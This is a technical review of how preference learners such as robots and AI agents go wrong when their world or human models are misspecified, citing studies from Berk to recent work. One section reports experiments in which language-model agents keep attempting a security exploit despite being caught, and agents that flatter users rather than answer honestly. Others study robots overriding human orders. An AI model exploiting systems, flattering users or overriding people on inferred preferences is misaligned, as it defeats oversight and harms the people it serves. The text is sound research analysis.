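The economists' reading is more generous to the person, but it does not help much when the map is wrong. It assumes that the private amounts are drawn independently each time and do not affect where actions lead. A ladder across the corridor violates both assumptions, because it will probably be there tomorrow and it changes what happens to anyone who goes that way. Ten detours in a row would need ten separate private reasons. A lasting dislike of the short corridor explains the detours more simply, so the model attributes the ladder's effect to the person's preferences.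 Rawat and Rust acknowledge that researchers assume independent draws mainly for computational convenience. Some methods let private amounts persist, but they are still burdensome.

### Learning when the truth is excluded

Ordinary Bayesian learning compares the permitted explanations with one another and moves towards the best of them, even if the best is poor. It does not detect that all of them are wrong, however much data it has.

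Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, studied where beliefs go in this case. With a correct model, they settle on the true value. With an incorrect one, they end up confined to a set that Berk called the asymptotic carrier, and may never settle down within it. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed for a much wider class of models that beliefs concentrate near the permitted possibilities with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. When there are two outcomes, with true probability p and model probability q, this divergence is

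D = p log(p / q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

Suppose the short corridor is blocked and the person takes the long way 90 percent of the time. The robot's model treats its map as correct and allows for two kinds of people: reliable ones, who take the long way 10 percent of the time, and careless ones, who take it half the time. The divergence from the person's actual behaviour is 1.76 for "reliable" and 0.37 for "careless". Nine detours in ten mornings multiply the odds that the person is careless by about a million. If the robot initially assigned this a probability of one in a thousand, it would now assign 99.9 percent. Yet even a careless person would take nine or more detours in ten mornings only about 1 percent of the time.

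The failure to settle down is also easy to reproduce with a person who takes the long way half the time and a robot that allows only for rates of 10 and 90 percent. Both rates are equally far from the truth, so the robot's belief will drift back and forth between them, with long periods of near-certainty about each.

The noisy-choice formula makes this kind of confidence more likely. It gives every action some probability, so the learner can explain any action it did not predict as a random error by the person.

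### Learners that act on their mistakes

A preference learner that acts influences its own data. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's approach to this case. In a Berk-Nash equilibrium, an agent takes the best actions given its beliefs, and its beliefs are the closest to the truth that its model permits, judged on the data those actions generate. Esponda and Pouzo proved that if behaviour settles down, it settles in such an equilibrium.

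One of their examples is an instructor who praises or criticises a student after a first performance and then watches a second. Both performances are random draws around the same average, and nothing the instructor says affects them. But the instructor does not allow for regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusually good or bad result to be followed by a more ordinary one. They believe the second performance equals the first plus an effect of praise or criticism. If they praise above-average performances and criticise the rest, they will find that students do 0.8 standard deviations worse after praise and 0.8 better after criticism. They will then start to criticise some good performances too. Because their model leaves out luck, they account for its effect by adjusting their estimate of the effect of their words.

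Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2018), in *Unrealistic Expectations and Misguided Learning*, study an agent who is certain of something false about themselves. In one case, a team member overrates their own ability, is disappointed by the team's results and concludes that their teammates are worse than they had thought.

In a simple version with invented numbers, a manager's ability is 5, but the manager is sure it is 6. A teammate's ability is 10. The manager decides how much work to delegate, and the best amount equals the teammate's ability. Output is the sum of the two abilities, minus half a unit for every unit the manager delegates above or below the best amount. The manager starts by delegating the right amount, 10, expects an output of 16 and gets 15. The manager cannot doubt their own ability, so they lower their estimate of the teammate's to 9.33, which would explain the 15. They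 then delegate less, output falls, and they lower the estimate again.

This stops when the manager thinks the teammate's ability is 8. They then expect an output of 6 + 8 = 14, and the true output is 5 + 10 − 1 = 14, so their forecasts are right on average. Heidhues and colleagues prove that such beliefs pass a statistical test that compares the errors the agent sees with the errors it should see, even with infinite data. The belief gets worse as wrong delegation does more harm. If each unit of wrong delegation reduced output by 0.8 instead of 0.5, the manager would settle on an estimate of 5.

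*Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning* supports the theory with evidence from human participants. Letting overconfident people experiment and gather new information did not correct their beliefs, and sometimes made those beliefs worse.

A robot that is certain of an outdated map resembles this manager. It attributes bad results to the user and may then override the user more often, which produces more bad results. This is only an analogy, but further results suggest when the loop would matter. If ability and the outside factor affect output only through some combination of the two, the agent can get the combination right and act optimally while being wrong about each part. Similarly, a robot can often predict who will use the short corridor without knowing why people avoid it, but it needs to know why when it has to decide whether to correct them.

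The other result is that underconfidence does less harm than overconfidence. A manager who thought their ability was 4 would settle on an estimate of 10.67 for the teammate and lose a third of a unit of output, whereas the overconfident manager loses a whole unit. Underconfidence corrects itself because acting on it produces results that contradict the mistaken belief. If this carries over to preference learners, it is safer for them to trust their maps slightly too little than slightly too much.

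### AI agents with restricted beliefs

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Esponda and Pouzo's framework to language models. In one of its games, an agent can act honestly for 10 points or try a security exploit. The exploit earns 100 points if it succeeds and loses 100 if the agent is caught, so it is worth trying only if the chance of being caught is below 45 percent. Suppose the agent can only believe that this chance is between 0 and 10 percent, but the true chance is 90 percent. However often it is caught, the agent will settle on 10 percent, the closest value it can believe. It then expects the exploit to earn 80 points on average, when it actually loses 80.

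The experiment used six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 Nano, none of which is among the strongest today. The system prompt set the agent's range of beliefs, and each model played 50 rounds with a record of its last ten results. Overconfident agents kept using the exploit almost every time, even when they were nearly certain to be caught. Pessimistic agents almost never used it, even when there was no risk. Agents with a wide range of beliefs used it less as the risk rose, but often did not stop completely.

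The results match the theory, but the prompts make them hard to interpret. A model that is told what to believe and then ignores its failures may just be following instructions. The experiment is better evidence of the effects of an imposed restriction than of which restrictions models acquire in training.

Their analysis of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong, shows a misfit that favours the user. The agent assumes that if agreement earns approval with probability θ, honesty earns it with probability 1 − θ. Suppose the true figures are 70 percent for agreement and 80 percent for honesty. An agent that always agrees observes 70 percent, concludes that honesty would earn only 30 percent, and never tries it. If it estimated the two probabilities separately and had some experience of each, it would learn that honesty earns more approval. In the experiments, the models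 were reliably honest only when honesty earned approval more than half the time and agreement less than half the time. A bad fixed assumption can therefore make a system too deferential as well as too quick to correct people.

### Why designers still fix the world model

One good reason for the usual design is that it saves computation. To test a candidate reward function, a learner has to compute how a person with those rewards would behave, which means solving a planning problem. With a standard method described by Rawat and Rust, doubling the number of situations makes each step take about eight times as much computation. When the world model is fixed and the reward is a weighted sum of K known features, economists can do most of this work in advance by solving K + 1 sets of equations once. If the world model could change too, they would have to solve them again for every candidate world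 model.

There are also more unknowns than the person's policy can determine. With 1,000 situations and four actions, a reward function has 4,000 entries and a world model has about four million. The policy provides only 3,000 numbers.

Sometimes the software's model is more accurate than the person's. The software in Lunar Lander has the exact physics of the game, while people's intuitions about motion are often wrong. Reddy and colleagues cite a classic study in which people's judgements about projectiles were closer to Aristotelian ideas than to Newton's, because people tended to ignore or underestimate inertia. If we change the corridor calculation so that the map is wrong one time in 10,000 and half of all people hold a false belief, one detour leaves a probability of only 0.0002 that the map is wrong. Rounding this to zero does little harm, but it becomes a problem when the map gets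 older and the model still treats the probability as zero.

A learner can allow for a wrong map without estimating four million numbers. For the corridor robot, it was enough to add one map with the short corridor blocked and give it a small probability. But someone had to think of that specific possibility first. A vaguer one, such as "something is wrong with the map", does not predict any particular behaviour, so the learner cannot easily weigh it against a slip, which gives every action at least some chance.

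## How far a wrong assumption moves the inferred values

No preference learner has an exact model of people or of the world, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct values. Some theorems show that it may not. Other theorems and several experiments suggest that it usually does, provided the errors are small and ordinary.

### Which errors are harmless

Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in a behavioural model a learner can tolerate when it has unlimited data. Let g be the way a person's reward function really turns into a policy, and f the learner's behavioural model. If the person's reward function is R*, the learner observes the policy g(R*) and settles on a reward function R_h that satisfies

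f(R_h) = g(R*)

The model f is robust to g if R_h is close enough to R* for every possible R*, the learner can explain every policy that g can produce, and R_h is also close enough to R* when f is correct.

R_h counts as "close enough" to R* under a lenient standard if the two have the same best policies, and under a strict standard if they rank all policies in the same order.

Skalse and Abate applied both standards to three behavioural models. In one, people choose optimally, and in another, they follow the noisy-choice formula. In the third, maximum causal entropy, they maximise their reward plus α times the randomness of their choices. This also gives the noisy-choice formula, with β equal to 1/α, but Q is then calculated assuming the person will keep choosing randomly later.

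| Learner's model | Errors it tolerates if only the best policies matter | Errors it tolerates if the whole ranking matters |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal choice | None | None |
| Noisy choice | Any that leave the best actions the most likely | A wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | A wrong α |

Suppose somebody values tea at 2, coffee at 1 and water at 0. They choose tea 60 percent of the time, but out of habit they choose water 30 percent of the time and coffee only 10 percent. A learner that uses the noisy-choice formula will correctly infer that tea is their favourite. It will also infer that they prefer water to coffee, so it will bring them water instead of coffee when the tea runs out.

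A wrong β only multiplies all the rewards by the same number, as in the result from Villin and colleagues, so it does not change their ranking. This holds only if the person has the same β in every situation. If they choose carefully at work and carelessly at home, the learner scales some rewards more than others, and the ranking can change.

None of the three models tolerates any error in the world model or the discount factor, even under the lenient standard. The same is true of any behavioural model in which changing the rewards without changing the ranking of policies leaves behaviour unchanged. This includes nearly all sensible models. A learner can sometimes avoid this problem if it has more information about the rewards. For example, if only one step in the problem earns any reward, the discount factor does not affect which policies are best.

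This test is very strict, because a reward function fails if it gets a single comparison slightly wrong. Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct world model would still lead to similar policies, and left the question for later work.

### A map that is wrong by 0.002

*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the pass-or-fail test with a distance between reward functions. The distance ignores shaping, overall scale and anything else that does not affect the ranking of policies. It is 0 if two reward functions rank all policies in the same order and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. Two roughly unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart.

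Skalse and Abate proved that a learner whose world model is even slightly wrong cannot guarantee a distance below 0.5. The same holds for a wrong discount factor.

The corridors show how this can happen. Suppose that taking the short corridor is worth 1,000 to the person if it is clear and −1,000 if it is blocked, while the long corridor is worth 0. The person correctly believes that the short corridor is clear with probability 0.501, so it is worth

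0.501 × 1,000 − 0.499 × 1,000 = 2

and with β = 1 they take it 88 percent of the time. The robot's map gives a probability of 0.499. On that map, the same behaviour fits somebody with the opposite wishes, who values a clear corridor at −1,000 and a blocked one at 1,000:

0.499 × (−1,000) + 0.501 × 1,000 = 2

The robot could therefore infer that the person hopes to find the corridor blocked. If somebody then corrected its map, it would recommend the long corridor. If it could block the short corridor itself, it might do so, and turn a gain of 1,000 into a loss of 1,000.

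A wrong discount factor has a similar effect when large gains and losses nearly cancel. Paying 1,000 now to receive 1,111 at the next step is worth practically nothing to someone with a discount factor of 0.9, but about 11 to someone with a factor of 0.91.

Another of Skalse and Abate's theorems concerns small errors in the policy, which a learner might make by estimating it from too few choices. If a person's policy changes smoothly with their rewards, a tiny error in the policy can completely reverse the preferences the learner infers. For example, somebody who values tea 0.01 above coffee chooses tea 50.25 percent of the time, and somebody with the opposite preference chooses it 49.75 percent of the time. By Skalse and Abate's distance, these two people are as far apart as possible. Confusing them would be a small mistake, though, since neither cares much which drink they get.

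Skalse and Abate acknowledge that their analysis is worst-case. One pair of reward functions can break a guarantee even if the learner would be accurate for most people. Ruling out strange reward functions in advance, such as one that favours blocked corridors, may restore some guarantees, but only if the person's real reward function is not ruled out too.

### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan reached a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, although they first constructed a case in which a tiny error in the behavioural model leads to badly wrong inferred values. They measured that error by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real policy and the one the model predicts.

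In their example, a person picks any number between 0 and 1. A parameter θ describes what the person likes: low numbers if θ is near 0 and high numbers if it is near 1. The learner assumes that the person follows the noisy-choice formula, which is nearly true. But if θ is below 0.001, the person is about a billion times more likely than the formula implies to pick a number in a tiny strip next to 1. If the strip is a trillionth wide, they still land in it less than once in a thousand tries, so their behaviour hardly differs from what the formula predicts. Yet if the learner's only observation is a choice of exactly 1, it infers that θ is near 1, when the true value may be near 0.

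Hong and colleagues proved that such a person exists for any problem with continuous actions, any set of observations and any behavioural model. However, the person's quirks have to coincide with the exact actions the learner happened to record, which Hong and colleagues consider unlikely in practice.

They then proved a limit on the error for better-behaved people:

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2 / c) × D

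Here D is the average divergence over the situations the person visits, and c measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to θ. The theorem requires c to be above zero for both the person and the model, a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that once an action becomes less attractive as θ rises, it must not become more attractive again as θ rises further. Most simple preferences satisfy this, but Hong and colleagues found a small navigation problem that does not. In that problem, going up is best when θ is below 4 or above 6, but not in between.

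Suppose somebody values tea 2 points above coffee, but a slight habit of reaching for coffee makes them choose as if the gap were 0.4 smaller. They choose tea 83 percent of the time instead of 88, which makes D about 0.01. If we limit the learner to gaps between 0 and 2, c is about 0.105, and the theorem limits the error to 0.44. The learner infers a gap of 1.6, so its error is 0.4.

For false beliefs, Hong and colleagues give a further limit on D:

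D ≤ 2 × (number of actions) × (largest reward) × Δ / (1 − γ)²

where Δ is the largest difference between the person's beliefs about an action's outcomes and the learner's world model. Once again, it makes no difference whether the person or the learner is wrong. The limit can also be very loose. With five actions, rewards of up to 3 and a discount factor of 0.98, a Δ of only 0.01 gives a limit of 750, which is far larger than any divergence we would expect from a real person.

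The experiments were more reassuring than this formula. In the simulation mentioned earlier, a person on one of three small grids could head for a goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer waypoint worth 1. Moves went astray 30 percent of the time, and the person either underestimated this or cared too little about the future. The learner chose the goal's value from 64 candidates between 1 and 4. Small differences between the person's policy and the learner's model of it led to small errors in the inferred value on all three grids. The size of the false belief predicted the error less reliably, because the same belief changed behaviour more on one grid than on the others.

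Hong and colleagues also used Lunar Lander, where the learner had to infer the position of the landing pad. They recorded 10 people playing and trained a policy to imitate them. The players tended not to allow for gravity, and crashed before reaching pads off to one side. The researchers then gave the learner behavioural models that mixed this imitation policy with near-perfect play. The more closely the model matched the players, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

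This is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. The learner had only one number to infer, and the theory assumes that the data have a unique best explanation. Mixing in more of the players' own policy also moves the model directly towards the truth, whereas a designer who adds one bias but overlooks another may not get closer. Skalse and Abate also object to the measure of error, because two reward functions can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders, as with the two people who barely care about tea.

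### Worst cases and ordinary ones

The pessimistic and optimistic theorems are compatible because they cover different cases. Skalse and Abate's guarantees have to hold for every reward function. Hong and colleagues exclude people whose choices respond erratically to their values, and run their experiments on a few plausible biases with moderate rewards.

As before, the error in the value of the short corridor is the difference in beliefs multiplied by the difference in value between the outcomes. With beliefs 0.002 apart and outcomes 2,000 apart, the error is 4, which is enough to reverse the person's choice. If being on time were worth 10 and missing the meeting 0, the error would be only 0.02. In that case, a robot given the correct value of 0 for missing the meeting would infer that being on time was worth 10.04.

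Real people's errors are probably closer to Hong and colleagues' simulations than to a quirk in a strip a million-millionth wide. But small probabilities and large stakes occur together, especially where there is danger. Suppose a person values an injury at −2,000 and believes that the short corridor carries a 0.002 chance of one. They will avoid the corridor as if using it lost them 4 points. If the chance is 0.001 on the robot's map, the robot will infer that they value an injury at −4,000. If the map leaves out the danger, no value of an injury can explain the detour, and the robot has to infer that they dislike the corridor or made a mistake. A small error in the map could therefore lead the robot to correct somebody who was avoiding a serious accident.

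### Treating a biased person as a noisy one

A limit proportional to the model's error still allows large mistakes in the inferred values when that error is large. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, excessive optimism and an exaggerated sense of control over random events. In one set of tests, the learner had to identify the person's reward function from 64 possibilities in small, randomly generated problems. When it treated biased people as merely noisy, it often did worse than if it had ignored their behaviour and kept its initial guess.

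In one example, a small reward is nearby and a larger one is further away. A person who looks only four steps ahead takes the near reward because they never consider the far one. A learner that assumes the person's choices are noisy infers that the near reward is worth almost as much to them as the far one.

Modelling the bias correctly did more than remove the error caused by the wrong assumption. In a driving simulation, the learner was given the driver's planning horizon and had to infer which of four reward functions the driver had, so random guessing would be right a quarter of the time.

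| Steps the driver planned ahead | Typical probability given to the true reward function |
|---|---|
| 3 | 50 percent |
| 5 | 44 percent |
| 7 | 25 percent |

Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged between two other cars whatever their reward function was, so the learner could infer almost nothing about that function from watching them. Drivers with shorter horizons also merged if they did not care much about speed, but went off the road to overtake if they did, so the learner could use their poor planning to infer how much they cared about speed.

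A learner that assumed the right type of bias but the wrong strength often still did much better than one that assumed noise. Modelling short-sighted people as short-sighted in a slightly different way also helped.

Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows real people's reward functions well enough to check what a learner infers. Their learner had the true world model, so when it modelled somebody as overoptimistic, that person really was. If its world model were outdated, the same method could attribute a bias to somebody who had judged the odds correctly.

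### Options the person did not have

A learner can have the right model of a person's values and of how they choose, and still go wrong if its model of the available options is wrong. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing that the shop also has a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that they like flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

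Suppose, in a similar case, that the shopper makes no mistake, but the cheap pack has sold out and the robot's stock list still includes it. The robot initially gives a 90 percent probability to the shopper being thrifty, which means valuing the cheap pack 3 points above the flashy one, and 10 percent to the shopper preferring the flashy pack by 1 point. With β = 1, a thrifty shopper who could choose either pack would buy the flashy one 4.7 percent of the time, and a shopper who preferred it would buy it 73 percent of the time.

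| Flashy packs bought | Probability that the shopper likes them, using the robot's list | Using the true list |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 percent | 10 percent |
| 1 | 63 percent | 10 percent |
| 2 | 96 percent | 10 percent |

The shelf holds only one pack, so buying it is no evidence of the shopper's taste, and the last column never changes. If the robot had been certain that the shopper was thrifty, it would have treated each purchase as a mistake and perhaps tried to swap the pack for a cheap one that was not there. It would make the same inferences if the cheap pack were on the shelf and the shopper had overlooked it, but then pointing out the cheap pack would help.

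To find out which errors of this kind matter most, Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across four grids that contained lava. They varied which routes the person could choose from and which were on the robot's list of available routes. They measured regret as the reward the robot lost compared with a robot that had the right list. Negative regret means the wrong list happened to help.

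| Robot's list compared with the person's | Was the best route open to the person? | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves some routes out | Yes | 0.04 |
| Adds some routes | Yes | −0.04 |
| Does both | Yes | −0.001 |
| Adds some routes | No | 0.228 |
| Does both | No | 2.059 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so a wrong list usually made no difference to what the robot did. The high average in the last row comes from a few very bad cases, with regret of up to 24.7. In one example, the person could choose between only two routes, both poor, and took the one with slightly less lava. Every other route on the robot's list was shorter and had less lava, so the robot inferred that the person wanted a long route with lava.

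The first two rows mirror each other because, if the person would choose the same route from either list, swapping the lists turns a loss into an equal gain. Freedman and colleagues proved that in that case the average regret is exactly zero, as long as each pair of lists is as likely as its reverse.

They suggest giving the robot a long list of options, because this makes the worst type of error less likely. The drawback, as the peanuts example shows, is that adding a better option that the person never had makes a sensible choice look like a strange taste. Adding options the person would have rejected anyway does little harm. A simple misunderstanding can also add a harmful option. In another of their tests, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, while the robot assumed they could also have stopped elsewhere and avoided the lava. That one difference led to a regret of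 0.666.

### When the person or the learner is still finding out

Recent work has set limits on the error in the inferred values when a person's knowledge is incomplete but improving. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study people who are still discovering what they like, and they divide this error into two parts. One part arises because the learner has seen only a limited number of choices, and the other because the person's own estimates are wrong.

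Suppose the errors in the person's estimates add up to about the square root of the number of choices they have made. Their average error is then 0.1 after 100 choices and 0.01 after 10,000, and the limit on the learner's error shrinks at nearly the same rate. But if the person never corrects a false belief, the part of the limit that comes from their errors stops shrinking, however much data the learner has. The limit is also weak when the person hardly ever chooses one of the options, because a small error in a tiny probability can mean a large error in the inferred value.

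*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) considers a learner whose world model is slightly wrong. The learner cannot see the state of the world directly, so it uses this model to estimate the state from what it observes. It infers people's rewards from their comparisons of pairs of recorded episodes. More comparisons reduce the error from limited data, but not the error from the wrong world model.

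That part could grow without limit, since the learner builds each estimate of the state on the previous one. Zolnouri and Cayci proved that it stays bounded if

(1 − m)(4 − 3u) < 1

Here m measures how quickly the influence of past states fades, from 0 (never) to 1 (immediately), and u measures how similar observations are in different states, with 1 meaning they give no information about the state. If m is 0.8 and u is 0.5, the left side is 0.5, and the learner's average error about the state is at most twice the error the wrong model adds in a single step.

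The condition is harder to meet when an obstacle lasts, such as a ladder left in a corridor. Suppose a blocked corridor has a 95 percent chance of still being blocked at the next step, and a clear one has the same chance of staying clear. Then m is only 0.1, and the condition holds only if u is above 0.96, meaning the robot's sensors reveal almost nothing about whether the corridor is blocked. The error may still be small, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But the theorem doesn't guarantee a small error for most lasting changes that a robot could observe.

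## Signs that the learner's own model is at fault

A learner can't use these limits to find out how far off its inferences are without already knowing how wrong its model is. But it can check how well the model predicts people's behaviour. After thirty detours in a row, for example, the corridor robot should have recognised that none of its explanations was good enough.

Researchers have built several systems that use such warnings. These systems are fairly good at detecting a mismatch between a model and a person, but much worse at identifying which is wrong.

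### Reading β as confidence in the model

A rationality coefficient near zero normally describes a person who picks actions at random. Fisac and colleagues, who study a drone flying in the same room as a walking person, interpret the coefficient as the drone's confidence in its model of that person. If the person's steps look random, the model has probably left out something that matters to the person.

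The drone keeps a list of about ten possible values of β, with a probability b(β) for each. When the person takes action a in situation s, it updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule:

b_new(β) = P(a | s, β) b(β) / Σ P(a | s, β′) b(β′)

Here P(a | s, β) comes from the noisy-choice formula, and the sum runs over every value β′ on the list. Between observations, the drone moves the probabilities slightly closer together, so older steps count for less and the drone can lose or regain confidence quickly.

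Suppose the corridor robot considers only two values of β, 2 and 0.1, and is 95 percent sure that β is 2. In its model, the short corridor is worth 3 points more than the long one. The chance that a person takes the long corridor is therefore 0.25 percent if β is 2, and 43 percent if β is 0.1. After a single detour, the robot gives the lower value a 90 percent probability. Its estimate of the chance that the person takes the short corridor next time falls from 98 percent to 62 percent. If it does not discount older observations, it needs to see four trips by the short corridor to bring the probability of the lower value back to 50 percent.

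These numbers would be the same under any of the four explanations of the detour, so a low β shows that the fit is bad, but not whether the cause is user error or the learner's own model.

Fisac and colleagues' drone only has to avoid a person, and it looks for a path on which its estimated chance of hitting them stays below 1 percent. When β, the drone's confidence in its model of the person, is low, the person's predicted positions spread over more of the room, and the drone changes its route to allow for them. Fisac and colleagues also suggest using a drop in confidence as a cue to re-estimate the rest of the model.

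### Walking around a coffee spill

The drone was tested on 48 recorded walks by 16 people in three set-ups. In the first, people walked straight to a goal on the drone's list of goals. In the second, they had the same goal but had to avoid spilt coffee that was missing from the drone's model. In the third, they walked to two listed goals and then back to their starting point, which was not on the list.

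The researchers replayed each walk while a simulated drone crossed the same space. One version of the drone inferred β as it went, and two others kept β fixed, one at 0.05 (hardly any confidence in the model) and one at 10 (almost complete confidence).

| Set-up | Closest distance to the person | Travel time |
|---|---|---|
| Known goal, clear floor | Similar for all three | Similar for all three |
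| Unknown coffee spill | Larger with inferred β | Shorter with inferred β |
| Unknown goal | Similar for all three | Several seconds shorter with inferred β |

With the coffee spill, the drone that inferred β almost always kept a safe distance. The overconfident drone came closer to people, as expected, but so did the one with β fixed at 0.05, even though it always allowed for people doing anything. Always treating the model as unreliable was therefore not a safe substitute for detecting when it failed. One possible reason is that a forecast spread over the whole room gives each spot so little probability that few paths exceed the 1 percent limit.

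The people in the recordings could not react to the simulated drone, and Fisac and colleagues assume that people ignore it anyway. This assumption is more plausible for a small drone than for a large robot.

Nakamura and Bansal (2022), in *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions*, applied the same idea to a neural network that predicts how cars will move. When confidence falls, their software widens the range of manoeuvres a self-driving car must allow for. They tested it on two recorded traffic scenes of types that were rare in the network's training data.

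In one scene, a driver started a U-turn from the rightmost lane. A simulated self-driving car travelling at 21 metres per second used the confidence estimate to detect the possible collision 52 metres before the stop line, and stopped in time. Without the estimate, it detected the danger only 10 metres before the line, braked as hard as it could and crashed. Confidence recovered later in the turn, as the network's predictions improved.

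In the other scene, a driver failed to give way at a stop sign. The network had expected the driver to stay behind the line because the cars nearby had done so. The driver and the network were both wrong, but the autonomous car only had to brake, which was the right response whichever was to blame. Nakamura and Bansal set the lowest permitted β by hand to keep the car safe in these same two scenes, so the results show that the method can work but not how often it would.

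Slow predictions had limited such systems to slow robots and one or two people. In *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation*, Lu, Bui and colleagues (2026) solved this by simulating 8,192 possible futures for a person in parallel on a graphics processor. Each simulation draws a goal and a value of β from the robot's current beliefs. Predicting ten steps ahead takes 0.008 seconds, about 300 times faster than a basic version of the same program on an ordinary processor.

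Lu and colleagues tested a wheeled robot among up to five people in a room of 9.6 by 5.4 metres. At first, the predictions for several people covered most of the free floor, and the robot became too cautious. The researchers therefore made the software assume that somebody standing still would not suddenly move fast. The robot still had some near misses, which they attribute to tracking errors and to mismatches between the model and the people. When a robot has low confidence in its model, it allows for so many possible movements that it may have no clear path, so its designers have to add assumptions that may themselves be wrong.

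### Orders that no preference explains

A robot that takes orders sometimes has to consider whether the person or its own model is wrong. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) studies a robot that receives an order at each step and can either follow it or do what it infers the person would prefer. The paper measures the robot's obedience, the probability that it follows an order, and its autonomy advantage, how much more reward it earns for the person than it would by always obeying.

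If the robot's model is correct and it makes the best use of past orders, the autonomy advantage is never negative, and it is positive unless the person always gives the best order. The more mistakes people make, the more such a robot can eventually gain for them, but the longer it takes to learn what they want. In the long run, it follows an order only if that order is the best one.

A wrong model can remove this advantage. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, people choose among ten actions, each described by ten features with random values. Milli and colleagues divide the values by β in the noisy-choice formula, so their standard setting of 2 corresponds to a β of 0.5 in this report. The robots estimate people's preferences by maximum likelihood, choosing the feature weights that make the past orders most probable.

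| The robot's list of features | Obedience compared with a correct list | Autonomy advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves out features the person cares about | Lower | Can be negative |
| Adds features the person does not care about | Higher | Positive |

A robot with missing features can do worse than one that simply obeys. A wrong β does not harm these robots, since it only rescales the weights. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should include too many features rather than too few.

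The explanation lies in which orders the robot's model can account for. Milli and colleagues call an order undominated if it would be the best action under at least one preference the robot can represent. Suppose a robot puts books on a low, middle or high shelf, and can represent people only as wanting their books higher or lower. It scores the shelves −1, 0 and 1 for height and multiplies the score by a weight w. The high shelf is best if w is positive, the low shelf is best if w is negative, and all three are equally good if w is zero, so no value of w makes the middle shelf better than both of the others.

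Now suppose the person orders the robot to use the middle shelf, because the high one is damp and a toddler can reach the low one. This order is dominated, meaning that nothing the robot could infer about w would give it a reason to prefer the middle shelf. It will therefore tend to put the books somewhere worse.

Extra features let the robot explain more orders. If the robot knows only one feature of each action, only two of the ten actions can be best, those with the highest and lowest values of that feature. With nine or more random features, any of the ten actions can be best under some set of weights.

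### A trial period of ten orders

Milli and colleagues turned this into a test of the robot's own model. They proved that a robot using maximum likelihood, with a suitable cap on the size of the weights, follows the first order it receives if and only if that order is undominated. So if dominated orders are rare when the robot's list of features is complete, a robot with a complete list should follow nearly all first orders.

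During a trial period, the robot obeys ten orders without question. For each one, it works out whether it would have followed that order if it had been the first it ever received. If it would have followed nearly all of them, the robot starts using its own judgement after the trial. Otherwise, its list of features is probably missing something, and it remains obedient. In the simulations, robots with this test earned more than robots without it when features were missing, and just as much when none were.

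The test does not work for every kind of learner. A robot that starts with prior probabilities for the person's preferences may refuse an undominated first order, so a refusal would not show that its list was incomplete.

Noisy people can also give dominated orders. Suppose someone cares only about height, values each step up at 1 point and has a β of 0.5. They will ask for the middle shelf 31 percent of the time, even though the robot's model is complete. After a typical trial period, the robot would keep obeying when it could have improved on the person's orders. This is probably the safer mistake, since the person is no worse off than with an ordinary obedient machine.

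A flexible model causes a more serious problem. Nine random features can explain any choice among ten actions, so a robot with nine features would pass the test even if the person cared about none of them. The simulated robots with complete lists had ten features, so their test could never raise a false alarm, but it also could not have detected a problem if all ten had been irrelevant.

The test would also miss the ladder in the short corridor. With only two options, the robot can always explain an order to take the long corridor by inferring that the person likes long corridors. The robot would then pass the test and start using its own judgement.

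### Corrections that waste effort

A physical correction provides more evidence than an order because it has a direction and a strength. Suppose a robot arm is carrying a cup, and its model can include people's preferences about the cup's height above the table but not about the cup's distance from them. Somebody pushes the arm away from their body, and the push also lowers it a little. A standard learner would infer that they want the cup lower.

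Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces*, avoid this inference by measuring how much of the person's effort was wasted. They compare the actual push, u, with u*, the gentlest push that would have changed the features the robot knows about by the same amount. They then estimate β as

β̂ = k / (2 (‖u‖² − ‖u*‖²))

where k is the number of directions in which the person can push. Suppose that k is 2 and that somebody pushes the arm 4 units sideways and 3 units down. The total effort is 4² + 3² = 25, but a push of 3 units straight down would have lowered the arm just as much with an effort of 9. The estimate is 2 / (2 × 16), or about 0.06. If the sideways part had been only half a unit, the estimate would have been 4. Somebody who mainly wanted the cup lower would probably not have pushed it sideways so hard.

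The robot converts β̂ into a probability that the correction was relevant, meaning that it concerned something the robot can represent. It does this using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then adjusts its weights in proportion to that probability, so a correction that is certainly irrelevant leaves them unchanged.

The researchers collected those pushes by asking 12 people to correct a seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup, changing the cup's height, its angle or its distance from them. They then calculated what β̂ would have been if the robot had known about only some of these features. The estimates were significantly higher when the correction was aimed at a feature the robot knew about (p = 0.0017). Corrections aimed at other features still changed the known ones noticeably, so a robot that learned from every push would have learned things nobody meant to teach it.

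In a second study, 12 people corrected the arm while it was learning. In two of the four tasks, the robot's model did not include the feature that needed correcting. In those two tasks, the new method had significantly lower regret than learning from every push (p = 0.001). There was no significant difference in the other two.

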